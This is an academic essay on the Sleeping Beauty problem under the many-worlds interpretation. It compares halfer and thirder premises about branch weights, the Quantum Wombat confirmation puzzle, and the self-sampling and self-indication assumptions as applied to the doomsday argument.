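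Quantum mechanics does not decide between the answers 1/2 and 1/3. The tails branch has a weight of 1/2 on Monday and still has a weight of 1/2 on Tuesday, so each waking can inherit the full weight of its branch. But the Born rule compares branches at a single time, when their weights add up to 1. To add Monday's weights to Tuesday's, a thirder needs the further premise that every waking counts with the full weight of its branch, while a halfer needs the premise that the wakings on a branch share its weight. Both premises agree with the Born rule when each branch contains one waking, so ordinary measurements cannot distinguish them. An Everettian can adopt either premise, so many worlds does not by itself force anyone to answer 1/3, or to answer 1/2, as Peter Lewis thought it did.

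Vaidman's short calculation assumes the thirder's premise. McQueen and Vaidman (2018), in *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability*, state the basic postulate as the rule that the probability of being in a world with given outcomes is that world's squared amplitude. Taken literally, this rule gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in being in the heads world, which is Zhang's answer. They may intend the rule only for cases with one observer in each world, but then it needs an addition to cover Beauty.

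Zhang's argument assumes the halfer's premise in much the same way. Suppose the researchers let Beauty sleep through the whole week after heads. The heads world would still have a weight of 1/2, but on waking she would be certain she was not in it. Her credence must therefore depend on what happens to her in each world as well as on its weight. A halfer can consistently hold that her credence depends on whether she wakes in a world and not on how often she wakes there, but this doesn't follow from the Born rule.

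Randall (2018), in *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, gives a reason for the halfer's premise, though he does not offer it as a thorough defence. He thinks we should count only cases that a physical process generates. If a machine replaces you with three copies and shows one a live cat and the other two a dead cat, there are three cases, and your probability of seeing the live cat is 1/3. In Beauty's experiment, Randall argues, only the coin toss generates cases, and the drug merely adds confusion. But the researchers, not the drug, cause the second waking when they wake Beauty again on Tuesday, and that is as much a physical event as the machine's copying.

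Sebens and Carroll have a somewhat better reason for the thirder's premise. Suppose a card, hidden from Beauty and displayed only on Monday, is a heart on the heads branch and a diamond on the tails branch. A halfer gives "it is Monday and the card is a heart" a credence of 1/2, but lowers it to 1/4 if the cards are swapped. Yet Monday looks the same in both versions, with Beauty awake near a heart on half the branch weight and near a diamond on the other half. The versions differ only in which card's branch has another waking on Tuesday. Under the separability principle, that difference should not affect Beauty's credence. The principle has some appeal of its own, but a halfer can reject it because they think the Tuesday waking does matter.

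Vaidman's 2001 paper contains another argument against sharing, which uses ordinary coins. The researchers run the experiment for two weeks, with a new toss each week, and on waking Beauty does not know which week it is. A halfer gives 1/4 to each of the four possible pairs of results. If both tosses landed heads, this week's toss certainly did, and if both landed tails it certainly did not. If there was one of each, one waking follows heads and two follow tails, so heads gets 1/3. Her credence that this week's toss landed heads is therefore

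1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12.

Zhang's approach gives the same number for two quantum coins, which produce four worlds of weight 1/4. A thirder answers 1/3 for both one week and two. Over a hundred years of weekly tosses, about 2,609 wakings would follow heads and 5,218 would follow tails, and the halfer's answer would also be very close to 1/3. Vaidman concludes that the halfer's approach is inconsistent unless the halfer denies that one week and two weeks should get the same answer. A halfer can deny this, because Beauty knows less when she has lost track of the week. But her credence about this week's coin then depends on how many other weeks the researchers repeat the experiment, even though those tosses have no effect on this one.

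## Whether more observers make a theory more likely

Peter Lewis's blindfolded observer is certain that many worlds is true. Someone less sure has to work out how experiments bear on the theory, which is difficult because many worlds implies more observers than its single-world rivals do. If waking twice makes tails more likely, as thirders believe, having two successors might also make many worlds more likely.

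### Wombat and the colored paper

Wilson calls his undecided agent Quantum Wombat. Wombat gives credence 1/2 each to many worlds and to a single-world theory on which measurement results are a matter of chance. He measures an electron's spin, with up and down equally likely, and does not look at the result. There are now two Wombats, on branches of equal weight, if many worlds is true, and only one if the single-world theory is true.

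Wilson compares him with Technicolour Beauty, a version of Sleeping Beauty based on work by Michael Titelbaum. Shortly after each waking, the researchers show Beauty a sheet of paper. If the coin landed heads, a second toss determines whether the paper is red or blue. If it landed tails, she sees red on one day and blue on the other, and a second toss determines the order. Wilson's description always put red on Monday, which would let a Beauty who knew that the coin had landed tails tell the day from the paper's colour. Bradley's reply to Wilson (2015) corrects this slip.

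| | Quantum Wombat | Technicolour Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | Single-world theory: up or down | Heads: red or blue |
| Two observations | Many worlds: up on one branch, down on the other | Tails: red on one day, blue on the other |

### How any result could support many worlds

Suppose Wombat looks and sees up. If he describes his evidence as "up occurs somewhere", many worlds gave it a probability of 1 and the single-world theory gave it 1/2. By Bayes' rule,

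P(many worlds | up occurs somewhere) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Seeing down would have had the same effect. After ten measurements, Wombat has seen one of 1,024 possible sequences. Many worlds guaranteed that this sequence would occur on some branch, whereas the single-world theory gave it a probability of 1/1,024, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of many worlds. This kind of confirmation is easy to get. As Bradley (2010) put it in *Confirmation in a Branching World*, the Ancients could have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds by thinking of the theory and observing the weather.

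Starting with a lower credence does not help much. Wilson points out that decoherence takes about 10^−20 seconds, which makes branching so frequent that the starting credence would have to be well below 10^−20. The problem also affects people who reject many worlds but think it might be true. In response, Huw Price suggested that Bayesian confirmation theory may not apply to many worlds, and Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold developed a special updating rule for it.

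Bradley thinks the ordinary rules are fine and that Wombat has misdescribed his evidence. He illustrates this with an urn that contains one ball after heads, equally likely to be big or small, and one ball of each size after tails. Suppose a small ball comes out through a hole too narrow for big balls. This was certain given tails and only half likely given heads, so the probability of tails rises to 2/3. If someone instead drew the ball at random, the probability of a small ball was 1/2 either way, so drawing one is no evidence about the coin. "There is a small ball" is true in both cases but leaves out how you learned it.

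Wombat's full evidence is that up occurs on this branch, which he learned, in effect, by random selection. If many worlds is true, the probability of this evidence is 1/2, because he could just as easily have been on the down branch. It is also 1/2 on the single-world theory, so his credence in many worlds doesn't change. Every result would support many worlds only if the selection guaranteed up whenever he sees up and down whenever he sees down, which is impossible for someone who sees only one branch.

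Wilson accepts this solution but corrects one step. A selection that does not guarantee both results need not be random, since it could select the up result 99% of the time. Bradley had relied here on Elga's restricted indifference principle, which conflicts with the Born rule when branches have unequal weights. Wilson appeals instead to the physical symmetry between two branches of equal weight. In *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* (2012), Bradley also stops relying on indifference. If the up result has a 70% chance on the single-world theory, the up branch has a weight of 70% on the many-worlds theory, and the evidence is again equally likely on both. This still assumes that credence should follow weight, which he leaves Everettians to justify.

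Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, finds the same mistake in a cosmology paper by James Hartle and Mark Srednicki about a universe that passes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose all 1,000 cycles are red on one theory, only one is red on the other, and nearly every cycle contains observers. Hartle and Srednicki's formula implies that seeing red leaves the two theories about equally likely, because on both some observer almost certainly sees red. When Barlow uses the evidence "we see red" instead, the probability of the mostly blue theory falls from 1/2 to 1/1,001, which is the answer both halfers and thirders get.

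### Bradley's challenge to thirders

Bradley's correction also defeats one argument for 1/3. If Technicolour Beauty sees red and describes her evidence as "red appears on some day", that evidence has a probability of 1 after tails and 1/2 after heads, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. But she has learned that today is a red day, which has a probability of 1/2 either way. Zhang objects that this argument treats overlapping events as if they excluded each other, even though red and blue both appear after tails.

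Thirders can do without this argument. According to Wilson, they should give heads 1/3 as soon as Beauty wakes, for Elga's reasons, and seeing the color of the paper should not change that probability. Bradley also challenges this position. Before Wombat looks at his result, he could be the only observer, the observer on the up branch or the observer on the down branch. If Beauty should give each of her three possible wakings 1/3, it seems that Wombat should do the same with his three possible positions. His probability for many worlds then rises to 2/3 merely because he made a measurement. A better description of the result cannot prevent this, because he has not seen the result yet. Bradley concludes that thirders must accept easy confirmation unless they can explain how the two cases differ.

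Wilson's explanation is that chance decides how the coin lands but not which physical theory is true. He calls a proposition "effectively chancy" for someone if it is or was a matter of chance and she has no evidence about it that is or might be inadmissible. On Sunday the toss is effectively chancy for Beauty. When she wakes, it might be Tuesday, in which case being awake would show that the coin landed tails. She can therefore no longer be sure that her evidence is admissible, and the Principal Principle no longer ties her credence to 1/2. If she learns that it is Monday, she can be sure again and returns to 1/2. Nothing similar happens to Wombat. Whichever theory is true was true all along, so his credence should not move.

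Bradley rejects this account even for the coin because, like David Lewis, he denies that "it is Monday" is admissible. He imagines a crystal ball that shows a picture of heads whenever a coin is going to land heads and otherwise shows nothing, so a blank ball is evidence for tails. Similarly, he argues, Beauty might have learned that it was Tuesday, which would have proved tails, so learning that it is Monday supports heads. The absence of a signal can be evidence, as he says, but what the ball shows depends on how the coin will land, whereas Beauty wakes on Monday either way. The comparison therefore does little to make her confidence in heads less strange.

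His objection to the role of chance is more persuasive. Suppose Beauty has credence 1/2 that an even number of stars will be visible on Monday night. The researchers wake her once if the number is odd and twice if it is even. There is no coin, so on Wilson's account she should apparently stay at 1/2 when she wakes. But if she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in an odd number rises to 2/3, as a halfer's credence in heads does. It is just as strange that learning the day tells her something about the stars. Wilson had discussed a similar case, with a mathematical theorem in place of the stars, and suggested that the answer there might be 1/2.

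Bradley also imagines an indecisive God who tosses a coin to choose between creating a many-worlds universe and a single-world one. The toss determines which theory is true, so Wilson would have to accept easy confirmation. It is hard to believe that our evidence for many worlds could depend on whether God tossed a coin or made up his mind. Wilson had considered a God who tosses a coin at every measurement to decide whether to create a second branch. He accepted that anyone certain of this story should come to favor the second branch, but he did not think this was a problem, because nobody has reason to believe the story. Bradley replies that the difference between the two kinds of God still needs explaining.

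The cases may differ in a way that does not depend on chance. Elga's argument works because Tuesday rules out heads, while learning that it is Monday should return Beauty to her Sunday credence. Neither up nor down rules out the single-world theory. If Wombat's credence in many worlds should be 1/2 after seeing up and 1/2 after seeing down, as Bradley holds, it must also be 1/2 before he looks. A thirder who relies only on Elga's argument can therefore treat the stars like the coin and still leave Wombat at 1/2. This defense is not available to thirders who think that all indistinguishable positions deserve equal credence.

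Widstam (2020), in *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty*, defends something close to Wilson's division on physical grounds. If many worlds is true and the coin is quantum, all three wakings are real, and Beauty should answer 1/3. If she is ignorant of a fact that is the same on every branch, only one of the possibilities is real, and she should answer 1/2. Widstam thus gives a reason for the division, which Wilson's appeal to chance did not, but the argument assumes that many worlds is true, and Wombat doubts that assumption.

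### Branching divides weight but a second waking does not

Thirders can also reply by appealing to branch weights. In an illustrative calculation, which comes from neither Bradley nor Wilson, they would multiply the credence in each hypothesis by the total weight of the positions the agent might occupy if that hypothesis is true, then scale the results so that each pair adds up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Starting credence | Total weight | Product | Final credence |
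|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-world theory | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Many worlds | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

A measurement splits Wombat's weight between two successors, whereas Beauty's second waking has as much weight as her first. After ten measurements there are 1,024 Wombats, but their weights still add up to 1. A thirder can therefore answer 1/3 without treating the larger number of observers as evidence for many worlds.

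The calculation assumes that weights can be compared across theories, so that a total branch weight of 1 counts as much as one observer in a single world. The rule Sebens and Carroll defended compares observers within one universe, so it does not establish this. Physicists set the total weight to 1 by convention, and doubling every amplitude would not change the theory's predictions. The best reason to accept the assumption is that a weight of 70% in one theory already plays the same role as a 70% chance in the other, so a weight of 1 should match a chance of 1. But both Wombats are real, and someone who counts people rather than weights will still say that many worlds contains more of them.

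### Self-sampling, self-indication and doomsday

Wombat's problem arises whenever theories imply different numbers of observers. Nick Bostrom formulated two principles for such cases. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that you should treat your own existence as evidence for each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) uses the name SIA for reasoning as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist, which in Bostrom's terms combines both principles. The calculations below use SIA in this combined sense.

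If each waking counts as an observer, SSA leads to the halfer's answer and SIA to the thirder's. Under SSA, the number of wakings after tails does not affect Beauty's credence in tails. Under SIA, tails gets twice the weight because it produces two wakings, so her credence in heads is 1/3.

The two principles disagree about the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed. It uses your place in the order of human births as evidence that humanity will not last long. Bradley reduces it to a case with at most two people. Either one person exists or two do, with a probability of 1/2 each, and each person is alone in a numbered cubicle. You find yourself in a cubicle and then learn that you are person 1. This was certain if there is only one person and had a probability of 1/2 if there are two. Your credence that there is only one person should be:

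| Principle | Before you learn your number | After you learn that you are first |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2 |

These are the halfer's and the thirder's credences in heads before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Under SIA, the initial preference for the larger population exactly cancels the doomsday argument and returns your credence to 1/2. The gap is much wider with realistic numbers. Widstam compares totals of 10^12 and 10^15 humans, at even odds. If you are about the 10^11th human, SSA gives the smaller total a probability of 1,000/1,001, whereas SIA leaves the odds even.

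SIA also has an unwelcome consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with the thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, one with a trillion trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion, and are about to run an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Barlow adds that if the gap between the populations is large enough, a follower of SIA should blame any contrary result on experimental error. He still finds the halfer's confidence about future coin tosses a more immediate and fundamental problem.

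Bradley regards many worlds as a real instance of the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning. Many worlds implies vastly more observers than a single-world theory, so SIA favors it merely because we exist. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* also concludes that SIA favors many worlds, other things being equal. Bradley argues that a doomsday argument cannot cancel this advantage, because learning which branch you are on does not favor the theory with fewer observers.

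Barlow proves that the conflict between the two approaches is unavoidable in general. He considers three plausible requirements. Observers should give equal credence to each position they might occupy in a given world. They should agree about the world with an outsider who has the same information. Their credences about the world should match the objective probabilities, given that there are any observers. No set of credences can meet all three requirements unless the number of observers is the same in every case where there are any. If weight replaces number, Wombat's problem avoids the conflict, because the total weight is 1 on both theories.

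Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to avoid the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion by using everything an observer knows about herself. They multiply the probability that a person with exactly her memories exists by the probability that she is the one selected out of all observers. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second, so population size cancels out. If Alice was born in Wales and knows only that everyone comes from Wales or the United States, her evidence supports a larger Welsh share of the population but not a larger population. In the two-person case, however, the method gives the same 2/3 as SSA, so it does not remove the doomsday argument. It also shares SSA's difficulty of choosing which observers to include in the draw, though Brewer and colleagues argue that any sufficiently large group leads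 to the same conclusions.

### From branches to populations

An Everettian can apply branch weights to populations whose size depends on a quantum event. Suppose a quantum coin decides whether one person or two are created. Both populations then exist, each on a branch of weight 1/2. If each person counts with the full weight of their branch, someone who does not know their number should assign probability 1/3 to being on the branch with one person. After learning that they are first, they should raise it to 1/2. SIA gives these same probabilities, but Widstam points out that SSA now does too, because all three people actually exist. An Everettian can therefore resist this doomsday argument without accepting SIA. They still need the thirder's premise that people on the same branch do not divide its weight among themselves, and that premise does not follow from the Born rule.

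This reasoning does not extend to rival physical theories. The presumptuous philosopher's two theories are not branches of one quantum state, so there are no amplitudes to compare. A thirder can answer Bradley by comparing total weights across theories, because branching does not increase total weight. But a larger universe has more people on every branch, which does increase it. If one theory has 10^24 people on each branch and the other has 10^36, the calculation that kept Wombat at 1/2 favors the second theory by a trillion to one. The calculation therefore avoids easy confirmation but not the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Thirders can avoid both by using weights only within a single universe, but they then need Elga's argument to justify answering 1/3 for an ordinary coin in a single world.

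The size of the human population probably depends partly on quantum events and partly on facts that are the same on every branch, such as the laws of nature. Branch weights can help Everettians only with the quantum events. For the other facts, Everettians have to choose between SSA, SIA and their alternatives on the same grounds as anyone else.
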